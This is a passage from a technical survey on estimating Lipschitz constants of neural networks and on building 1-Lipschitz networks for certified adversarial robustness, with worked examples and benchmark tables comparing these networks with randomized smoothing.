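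The first neuron is active only for positive x and the second only for negative x, so their slopes of 1 never add. The bound of 2 would be right if both were active at the same input. If we chain ten copies of this network, the output is still x and the Lipschitz constant still 1, but the product bound grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A certificate based on that bound would give a radius about a thousand times too small.

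### Directions, scales and softmax

Layers can also stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two entries by 4 and the second by 1, and the next layer, after a ReLU, multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 4. Each layer has an l2 constant of 4, so the product bound is 16. But neither entry grows by more than a factor of 4 overall, so the true constant is 4.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated how far the product of layer constants can exceed the true constant. They assumed that each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and that these directions are random. A ReLU between two layers can improve their alignment by zeroing entries, but in high dimensions even the best choice of entries gives an overlap of only 1/π, or about 0.32. The true constant is then smaller than the product by a factor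 of about π for each activation layer, or about 97 for five linear layers with four activation layers between them. They present this as the best improvement to hope for, since real layers have several strongly stretched directions and training can align them.

Part of the excess depends only on how the weights are scaled. For any positive number c, ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. In the example with the factors (4, 1) and (1, 4), halving the first neuron's incoming weight and doubling the second's turns both layers into multiplication by 2. The product bound falls from 16 to the exact value of 4. Kuang and colleagues prove that rescaling can also make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

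They also searched for the best scaling of a small handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The search took 31 seconds and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94.

Softmax adds looseness of a similar kind, because the product bound includes its worst-case factor of 1/2 even where the classifier is confident. For example, suppose a two-class network has one input x and scores m/2 and −m/2, where m equals x while |x| is below 5 and changes ten times as fast beyond that. The scores have an l2 constant of 10/√2 ≈ 7.07, so the product bound for the probabilities is half that, or 3.54. At x = 0, softmax is at its steepest but the scores change slowly, so the probabilities change at a rate of 0.354. Beyond |x| = 5, the scores change fast, but the top probability is above 0.993, so the rate is at most 0.094. The true constant is therefore 0.354, a tenth of the bound.

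### The exact constant is hard to compute

For a ReLU network, the Jacobian depends only on which neurons are active. In a network with one hidden layer, one output and output weights of 1, the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' incoming weight vectors. If every combination of active neurons can occur, the l2 constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of these weight vectors. With 100 neurons there are about 10³⁰ subsets. Scaman and Virmaux used this kind of network to prove that computing the exact l2 constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

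*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness of the one-hidden-layer problem to every lp norm. With a second hidden layer, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor, because the approximation would have to be zero exactly when the true constant is zero, and detecting that is already hard. For example, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) has a product bound of a million, but its true constant is zero because the outer ReLU never receives a positive number and so always outputs zero.

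Under a standard conjecture about running times, the time needed to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer has an exponent that must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. An exhaustive search may work for two inputs, but a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072. Unless P = NP, any method that is fast on all networks must give very loose bounds on some of them.

### Treating neighbouring layers together

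SeqLip, which Scaman and Virmaux introduced in the same paper, replaces the product over single layers with a product over pairs of neighbouring layers. It splits each inner weight matrix into two factors, whose singular values are the square roots of the original ones, and assigns one factor to each of the two pairs that share the layer. For each pair, it finds the activation slopes between 0 and 1 that maximize how much the combined matrix can stretch an input. Multiplying these maxima gives an upper bound that accounts for misaligned directions.

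The search for the worst slopes still takes time exponential in the layer's width. A layer with 20 neurons has about a million on-off patterns, which a computer can check one by one, but a layer with 40 has about a trillion. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a gradient ascent method called Greedy SeqLip. It can miss the maximum, so its result is not a proved upper bound, although it was within 0.01% of the exact SeqLip value on their small networks.

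The method was tested on networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, where a grid search gives a close lower bound on the true constant.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, the SeqLip estimate is about one-eighth of the product bound, but still about 144 times the grid-search value. The product bound grows much faster with depth than the function's actual steepness.

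For AlexNet, Greedy SeqLip reduced the estimate from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. (The smaller product given earlier for AlexNet came from different weights.) The method also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, so the 5.45 million figure is an approximation and cannot be used to certify robustness.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) bounds the Lipschitz constant without searching through activation patterns. It uses the fact that ReLU and many other activation functions never decrease and never have a slope above 1. The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) shows how this gives a bound.

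Change x by d, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the two ReLU outputs. Then a lies between 0 and 3d, and b lies between 0 and 2d, so a(3d − a) and b(2d − b) are never negative. Now expand both sides of

9d² − (a − b)² = 2 · a(3d − a) + 3 · b(2d − b) + (3d − a − b)² + b².

They agree, and every term on the right is at least zero. Hence |a − b| ≤ 3|d|, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 3. The product bound is √13 · √2 ≈ 5.10, and the best rescaling only reduces it to 5.

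The proof depends on multiplying the two inequalities by 2 and 3. LipSDP finds such multipliers for a whole network, one for each neuron, by solving a semidefinite program, which is an optimisation problem that requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Any multipliers that meet this condition give a valid bound, and the solver searches for those that give the smallest one.

The table compares the methods on the three small examples. SeqLip and LipSDP happen to agree on all of them.

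| Function | Product bound | After best rescaling | SeqLip and LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Factors (4, 1), ReLU, factors (1, 4) | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) | 5.10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

LipSDP does not improve the bound for the first function because it ignores the biases. If the weights stayed the same but both biases were 1, the function would be ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x). Both neurons would be active between −1 and 1, and the slope there would be 2. A bound that holds for every choice of biases therefore can't be below 2, or below 1,024 for the chain of ten copies.

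Kuang and colleagues show that this loss grows with width. In one construction, half the neurons add ReLU(x + bias) to the output and the other half subtract it. With 100 neurons, the product bound is 100. The true constant is 0 if all biases are equal, because the neurons cancel, and 50 if the added and subtracted neurons switch on at different points. A method that ignores biases must return at least 50 in both cases.

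The original LipSDP paper also included a version that relates pairs of neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that this version has counterexamples, so it uses one multiplier per neuron.

### How far semidefinite methods scale

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so the computation needed to solve the program grows quickly with the network's depth and width. One shortcut is to use a single multiplier for each layer. In the example with the factors (4, 1) and (1, 4), this gives a bound of 8.5, compared with 4 for separate multipliers and 16 for the product bound.

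ECLipsE, published in 2024, replaces the large program with a small one for each layer. For each layer, it computes a matrix that defines a weighted length for changes in the layer's output, such that this length is never more than the l2 length of the change in the network's input. At the last layer, it converts the weighted length into an ordinary Lipschitz bound. The matrix can record that changes have grown in some directions and shrunk in others, which the product bound loses by reducing each layer to a single number.

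*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these methods scale. ECLipsE's running time grows linearly with depth, its memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with a formula, so it runs very quickly even on deep networks, but its bounds are looser. Several newer formulas often improve on it with a similar amount of computation. EP-LipSDP rewrites the full LipSDP problem, keeping the same optimum, so that gradient-style optimisation can solve it with much less memory.

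Methods with the same optimum can give different bounds when time is limited. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) compared 13 algorithms on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, with a limit of ten minutes per run. In the tests with 40 neurons per layer, LipDiff, which also reformulates LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem, gave the loosest bounds. LipSDP and two related methods gave the tightest, but LipSDP's running time rose rapidly with depth. ECLipsE's bounds were somewhat looser than the tightest. SeqLip produced no result even with five layers, as expected given the number of patterns at that width.

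On the trained digit network mentioned above, Kuang and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.88 with ECLipsE in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and expected LipSDP to take several times longer. The ECLipsE bound makes every certified radius 50% larger than the original product bound of 26.78 does. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of the reduction in about a tenth of the time. They report that the gap left after rescaling almost disappears for some networks, such as those trained with adaptive optimisers. Rescaling is therefore worth trying first.

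All these methods rely on activation functions that act on each entry separately, so they can bound a network up to its logits, but a softmax inside the network needs its own analysis.

### Polynomial optimisation and exact search

For a network with one output, the l-infinity Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries. LiPopt, which Latorre, Rolland and Cevher introduced in 2020, expresses this sum as a polynomial whose variables are the activation slopes, between 0 and 1, and a sign for each input. The polynomial's maximum is an upper bound on the constant, and a series of convex programs gives upper bounds on that maximum. Later programs can give tighter bounds but are much larger. Networks with few connections need less computation because each term involves only a few variables.

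For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the polynomial is t(3s₁ − 2s₂), where t lies between −1 and 1, and its maximum is 3. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the polynomial is t(s₁ + s₂), and its maximum is 2. The true constant is 1 in both cases, but even an exact solution gives a larger value because the slopes can again vary independently.

To reach the exact constant of 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a method has to check which neurons can be active at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis do this in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020). They give each neuron a binary variable, constrain it to match the sign of the neuron's input, and solve a mixed-integer program for the largest l1 or l-infinity norm of the gradient within a chosen region. The constraints exclude the case in which both neurons contribute their full slope, so the result is 1. In the worst case, the running time doubles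 with each neuron that can be either on or off within the region.

Branch-and-bound methods divide the problem into cases, compute an upper bound for each and subdivide those with the largest bounds. Stopping early still leaves a valid upper bound, so one can choose how much computation to use. Biertümpfel and colleagues (2026) combine an exponential-time search with semidefinite programming. According to Kuang and colleagues, this addresses some of the weaknesses of LipSDP described above.

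### Local bounds over a region

A certificate for one image only needs a Lipschitz bound near that image. The simplest local methods start with an interval for each input value and calculate the interval that contains each neuron's input. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if its input is always positive and 0 if its input is always negative, so only the remaining neurons have an uncertain slope.

For x between 1 and 3, both neurons of ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) are always active, so the local constant is exactly 3 − 2 = 1. For x between −1 and 3, both neurons may be active or inactive, and the bound is 3 again. Similarly, the bound for the chain of ten copies is 1 on any interval that excludes zero and 1,024 on any interval with zero in its interior. Kuang and colleagues point out that such methods become uninformative over large regions.

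Xu and Sivaranjani combine this idea with the layer-by-layer semidefinite method. For a region around a chosen input, they compute each neuron's input value at the centre and a Lipschitz bound for that value. They multiply this bound by the region's radius to limit how far the value can move, which narrows the range of possible slopes. They then use the narrower ranges to bound the next layer. If all slopes in a layer are known exactly, the layer is linear over the region, and they merge it with the next one. In their experiments with very small regions, the bound approached the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the centre, and no valid local bound can be smaller than that norm.

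A global constant needs one computation for the whole network, but a local one needs a new computation for each image.

Interval calculations lose information when several neurons depend on the same input. For x between −1 and 3, ReLU(3x) lies between 0 and 9 and ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 6, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −6 to 9 for their difference. The true range is 0 to 3. A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. Here, ReLU(3x) is at most 2.25x + 2.25 and ReLU(2x) is at least 2x, so the difference is at most 0.25x + 2.25, which never exceeds 3. The same method gives a lower bound of −3.

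Verifiers often apply linear relaxations to the difference between two class scores. If the lower bound on this difference is positive over the whole region, the prediction cannot change, and no Lipschitz constant is needed.

### Bounding softmax over a region

The same approach can replace the single constant for softmax. Suppose three scores are (4, 0, 0) and each can move by up to 0.5. The top probability starts at 0.965. Under the l-infinity constant of 1/2, it could fall by as much as 0.25, to 0.715. Its exact minimum is 0.909, reached when the top score falls by 0.5 and the other two rise by 0.5. Its exact maximum is 0.987.

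Even this exact range can be too wide for the next calculation, because it doesn't capture how the scores move together. If the network raises or lowers all three scores by the same amount, the probability stays at 0.965. A verifier can use this fact only if its bounds are functions of the scores instead of fixed numbers.

Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, use linear functions. They break softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a multiplication, and place straight-line bounds around the nonlinear steps. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, use curves instead, with a convex function below softmax and a concave one above. These shapes still allow efficient optimisation. One pair of bounds starts by writing the top probability as

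s₁ = 1/(1 + exp(x₂ − x₁) + exp(x₃ − x₁)).

The lower bound comes from replacing each exponential with the straight line joining its values at the two ends of its range. The exponential lies below this line, so the replacement makes the denominator larger and the fraction smaller. The upper bound comes from keeping the exponentials and replacing the reciprocal with the straight line joining its two end values.

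In the example, the differences x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁ range from −5 to −3. When both equal −4, as they do whenever all three scores shift by the same amount, the two curves limit the top probability to between 0.947 and 0.966. This interval is about a quarter as wide as the one from 0.909 to 0.987.

Curves improve on straight lines mainly when the region is wide. In this example, a tangent to the lower curve at its middle is never more than 0.002 below the curve. If two tied scores can each move by 1 instead, the true probability can reach 0.88. The lower curve is exact at that point, but its tangent at the middle of the range gives only 0.37. Averaged over all score differences in the range, the curve is 0.22 below the true probability and the tangent is 0.29 below it. Both gaps are large, so a wide region may still need to be divided into smaller ones.

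### When a tighter estimate is not enough

A better estimate can only remove the gap between the computed bound and the true constant. If the true constant is itself too large, the certified radius will still be too small to be useful.

With a margin of 10, the plain l2 certificate reaches the common test radius of 36/255 only if the Lipschitz constant is at most about 50. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, and multiplying its layer constants gave a bound of 4.5 million. Greedy SeqLip reduced the estimate to 820,000, which is still more than 10,000 times the limit of about 50.

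They also searched for steep points of this network and found a local constant of about 108. The global constant must be at least that large, so even computing it exactly could not give a radius above 0.066 for a margin of 10. A lower bound like this can show that a tighter global estimate is not worth computing. A local or pairwise bound may still give a larger radius if the steep points lie far from the image or affect other classes.

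No method can correctly certify a radius larger than the distance to a known adversarial example. For the ResNet-56 image described earlier, that distance is about 0.07, so no correct certificate can reach 0.141. Certifying 0.141 would require changing the network, for instance by limiting each layer's constant during training. Brau and colleagues describe networks of this kind, whose predictions can be certified with a single evaluation.

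## How much robustness do networks built with bounded layers certify?

If every layer of a network has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound for the whole network is 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. At the commonly used radius of 36/255, the best such networks certify about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images and 41% of ImageNet images. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, they certify 22%, less than half of what randomized smoothing achieves.

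A Lipschitz bound of 1 does not by itself enlarge the certified radii, because dividing any network's scores by its product bound gives a bound of 1 and leaves the radii unchanged. To certify useful radii, the layers must also avoid shrinking the changes that separate the classes.

### Why orthogonal weights keep the bound tight

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. The squared length of Wv is then vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv, so W preserves the length of every vector and all its singular values are 1. In an ordinary network, the product bound is loose because each layer stretches a different direction the most. Orthogonal layers scale all directions equally, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so a chain of orthogonal linear layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth.

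*LipSSD* (2026), which builds an object detector from 1-Lipschitz layers, keeps all singular values close to 1 rather than limiting only the largest, because small ones weaken the gradients used in training. Small singular values also reduce the margin. If ten layers each halve the change that distinguishes a cat from a dog, that change is 1,024 times smaller by the time it reaches the scores, but the Lipschitz bound is still 1.

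The activation function should preserve lengths too, which is why many of these networks use MaxMin instead of ReLU. With square orthogonal layers and MaxMin, the Jacobian is orthogonal wherever it exists, so the local Lipschitz constant there is 1. The last layer is an exception because it reduces hundreds or thousands of features to a few class scores. Luo and colleagues show that a wide matrix with WWᵀ = I still has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but maps some directions to zero.

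### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

An ordinary gradient step changes each weight separately, so an orthogonal matrix does not stay orthogonal. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, counteract this with a penalty. They add to the training loss

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

for each weight matrix, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that these steps are identical to a classical algorithm by Björck and Bowie for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

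There is time for only a few such steps per training update, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 50 layers has a constant of 1.01, the product is 1.64. A certificate for such a network has to use the constants computed after training, not the intended value of 1.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a network during training when its outputs for two nearby inputs are more than 0.032 times as far apart as the inputs, but the penalty does not guarantee this limit. After training on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded it, and the average ratio was 0.081. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average was below the limit at 0.028, but a quarter of the pairs still exceeded it. The paper therefore presents its robustness results as empirical and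 does not call its radii certified.

A parameterization avoids the problem by computing W from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula uses the matrix exponential:

1. Take any square matrix θ and compute A = θ − θᵀ. Then Aᵀ = −A, which makes A skew-symmetric.
2. Compute W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ...
3. Transposing every term of the series gives Wᵀ = exp(−A). Since exp(−A) · exp(A) = I, W is orthogonal.

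For θ with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and W is a rotation by one radian, with rows (0.54, −0.84) and (0.84, 0.54). W stays a rotation however gradient descent changes θ.

A program can compute only finitely many terms of the series. In this example, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix with rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5), which makes every vector 12% longer. Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC) applies a truncated series to convolutions. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that SOC layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 because of the truncation.

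The table lists other formulas, in which A is again θ − θᵀ, V is a matrix with fewer columns than rows, and D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the sums of the absolute values in each row of θᵀθ.

| Method | Weight matrix or layer | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | All 1 |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | All 1 |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | All 1 |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | At most 1 |
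| CPL | x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b) | Nonlinear, constant at most 1 |

LOT computes the square root iteratively, and Lai and colleagues found that LOT can lose orthogonality for some starting weights, even with 64-bit numbers. Their BRO layer needs no iteration. It reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves directions at right angles to them unchanged. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but in their experiments deep networks of BRO layers performed as well as the alternatives.

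AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) only rescales the columns of θ. For the earlier example matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), θᵀθ has row sums of 3 and 15, so AOL divides the columns by √3 and √15. The result has singular values 1 and 0.45. Hu and colleagues note that training tends to bring AOL and CPL layers close to orthogonality.

CPL is a residual layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, although the rule for added outputs would give a higher bound. The tighter bound holds because the layer subtracts its residual term from the input. Its Jacobian is I − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀSθ, where S is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes between 0 and 1. The subtracted term has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

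Cayley, LOT and BRO make a convolution orthogonal by applying their formulas to the small matrix at each frequency, because making the kernel orthogonal does not make the layer orthogonal. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even when the trained network classifies an image.

### LipNeXt's updates

LipNeXt trains the orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix, so W never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices:

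1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Compute K = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2, the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG. This removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths.
3. Replace W by W · exp(−αK), where α is the step size.

In practice, LipNeXt trains with a version of the Adam optimiser that replaces K with a running average. Because the step size is around 0.001, the exponent is small and a few terms of the series are enough. If the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the quadratic term, and the step lengthens any vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so the program resets all singular values to 1 after each pass through the training data. Without the reset, the CRA of a CIFAR-10 model at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

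Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind for convolution kernels. LipNeXt instead moves information between pixels with shifts. Each block applies an orthogonal matrix to the channels of every pixel, shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and applies the inverse of the first matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries. The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1, so it never shrinks a sufficiently small change. Without the shifts, the CRA was only 53.6%. It was 67.4% when all channels were shifted, possibly because this loses information about where features were.

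### Losses that enlarge the margin

An ordinary network can reduce its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't increase the certified radius. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so it has to reduce the loss by placing its decision boundaries further from the images. The loss function determines which images end up further from a boundary.

Tsuzuku and colleagues required the true class to lead by a fixed offset m. Prach and Lampert, who developed AOL, added a temperature t to this loss:

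t · cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m · e_y)/t), y),

where y is the true class and e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. With two classes and a margin of M, the loss falls at the rate 1/(1 + exp((M − m)/t)) as the margin grows. Suppose m is 0.2, the margin needed for a radius of 36/255, and an image already has a margin of 0.5. At t = 0.1 the rate is 0.05, so training mostly ignores the image. At t = 1 it is 0.43, nearly as high as the 0.5 for an image exactly at the required margin. A high temperature therefore keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient. According to Brau and colleagues, this raises CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.

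Dividing the scores by t has the same effect on softmax as giving the network a Lipschitz constant of 1/t. *LiST* (2026) makes this connection explicit in its training method.

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, turns certification into a classification problem. It adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, where ε is the radius to certify. The prediction has a certified radius of at least ε if the extra class does not have the highest score. For the scores (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) with L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the extra class scores 1.4, which is below 3.0, so the prediction is certified. With L = 20 the extra class scores 5.2, so the prediction is not certified. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all classes, including the extra one.

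EMMA, the loss used for LipNeXt, gives the wrong classes offsets that change from image to image, instead of a fixed offset. According to Brau and colleagues, the network then has to gain distance mainly from whichever wrong class is close.

Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. An earlier loss rewarded larger margins, and they found this reward could dominate the gradient. Their logit annealing loss gives an image less weight once its margin is well above the target, which leaves more capacity for images not yet certified.

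### Certified accuracy on images

The table shows CIFAR-10 results, compiled by Hu and colleagues, for networks trained without generated images. LiResNet penalises an estimate of its Lipschitz constant during training, SLL combines the ideas of CPL and AOL, and BRONet uses BRO layers with logit annealing.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
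|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

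LipNeXt has the highest CRA at the two smaller radii, but AOL has the highest at 108/255, where SLL also outperforms both LipNeXt models. The best network therefore depends on the radius, though AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. The larger LipNeXt model has a higher CRA than the smaller one at 36/255 but a lower one at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small training set.

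On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% CRA at 36/255. BRONet reaches 37.6% CRA with 86 million parameters, and 40.7% when generated images are added to its training data. LipNeXt used no generated images here, but it leads the higher BRONet result by only half a point with more than 20 times as many parameters.

The difference is larger at a radius of 1. A separately trained 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters. CRA increases slowly with model size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096, which takes about sixteen times as many parameters, raised CRA at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth beyond 32 blocks added less than one point.

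### Randomized smoothing at the same radii

At large radii, smoothing certifies far more images than networks built with bounded layers do. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the denoising system described earlier certifies 51.6% with ordinary vote counting, against 22.4% for LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 58.3% at radius 0.5, which is more than LipNeXt certifies at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), where its best result is 55.8% even with generated training data.

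These comparisons differ in more than the certification method. Smoothing can use large pretrained denoisers and image transformers, which would need to be redesigned for use in 1-Lipschitz networks. Many smoothing studies also test only 1,000 images or fewer, because certification is slow.

*RRISE* (2026) cites figures for randomized smoothing of up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours to certify 50,000 images, or about 108 seconds of GPU time per image. A 1-Lipschitz network produces its certificate in a single evaluation. Smoothing needs only around 100 copies to make a prediction without a certificate.

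A smoothing certificate always has some chance of being wrong. With a failure probability of 0.001 per image, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be invalid on average. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable in security-critical uses, and say that a lower failure probability would take many more copies. For confident predictions, however, the same number of copies can give a much lower failure probability with only a slightly smaller radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, lowering the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

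Smoothing has its own tradeoff because it normally uses one noise level for all images. Low noise gives high accuracy at small radii, but certifying large radii requires high noise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level depend on the image. They prove that the certificate remains valid within any region where the chosen level stays constant. To guarantee such a region, they also smooth the model that chooses the level and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The failure probabilities add up, so each step gets half of the permitted total.

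In relative terms, their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% higher at radius 0.5 and 15.7% higher at radius 1 than that of earlier methods with image-dependent noise. The extra model increases the computation per prediction by about 60%.

### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85.0%, well below that of ordinary networks, which exceed 90%. The limit on the Lipschitz constant does not by itself explain this gap, because any two-class classifier can be given a 1-Lipschitz score without changing its predictions. The new score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by d changes this score by at most d, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks that aim for such a score.

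The available layers must also be able to represent such functions. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an ordinary network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both linear layers then have a constant of √2. Dividing each layer by √2 makes it 1-Lipschitz but reduces the output to |x|/2. If MaxMin replaces ReLU, it sorts the scaled first layer's output, (x/√2, −x/√2), into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then outputs exactly |x|.

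Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with bounded weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired. Their proof uses the fact that these networks can compute the maximum and minimum of any two functions they can represent. Brau and colleagues note that the result is for the l-infinity norm and does not immediately carry over to l2.

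ReLU is sufficient if the network has residual connections. A one-dimensional CPL layer with θ = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which is −|x|. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. This theorem, too, covers only functions with one output. Brau and colleagues know of no proof for several outputs, which most classifiers have.

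The theorems do not bound the network size needed or show that training will find the right weights. The experiments suggest that network size and the amount of training data account for much of the lost accuracy. A LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a CRA of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

Generated images also make the choice of layer less important. When Lai and colleagues trained seven types of 1-Lipschitz network with them, CRA at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. More data brings diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

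Training a network to certify larger radii lowers its clean accuracy. Of the two large ImageNet models, which have the same design, the one trained for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and the one trained for radius 36/255 has 57.0%. The size of the drop also depends on the task. In the prototype experiments, making the Lipschitz penalty 100 times stronger reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on a small subset of ImageNet.

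Part of the apparent loss may come from the certificate rather than the network. Massena and colleagues compared certified and attacked accuracy on 1-Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of an image. On 500 pet images, the gap between the two widened as the radius grew. They offer three reasons: the certificate allows for output changes that no small input change can produce, attacks may miss the worst case, and large radii call for networks that trade more accuracy for robustness.

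On one of these networks, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound at an l2 radius of 0.1, and it took about 2,000 times as long. Even then, the Lipschitz bound certified only slightly fewer pixels.

### Certificates in l-infinity

An l2 certificate guarantees little against an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. On CIFAR-10, the l2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of only about two thirds of a grey level in every colour value, while attack benchmarks commonly allow 8 grey levels, which corresponds to an l2 length of 1.74.

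Orthogonal layers have no good equivalent in l-infinity. The only square matrices that preserve the l-infinity length of every vector just reorder its entries and change some of their signs, so they cannot combine features. Any other square matrix with absolute row sums of at most 1 shrinks some changes to its input. For instance, a neuron that averages two inputs passes on a full change only if both inputs move in the same direction.

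SortNet, a network designed for l-infinity, relies on sorting instead. Each neuron adds a learned shift to its inputs, sorts their absolute values and takes a weighted sum, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1. None of these steps can increase an l-infinity distance. A neuron that puts all its weight on the largest value passes on any change in that value in full.

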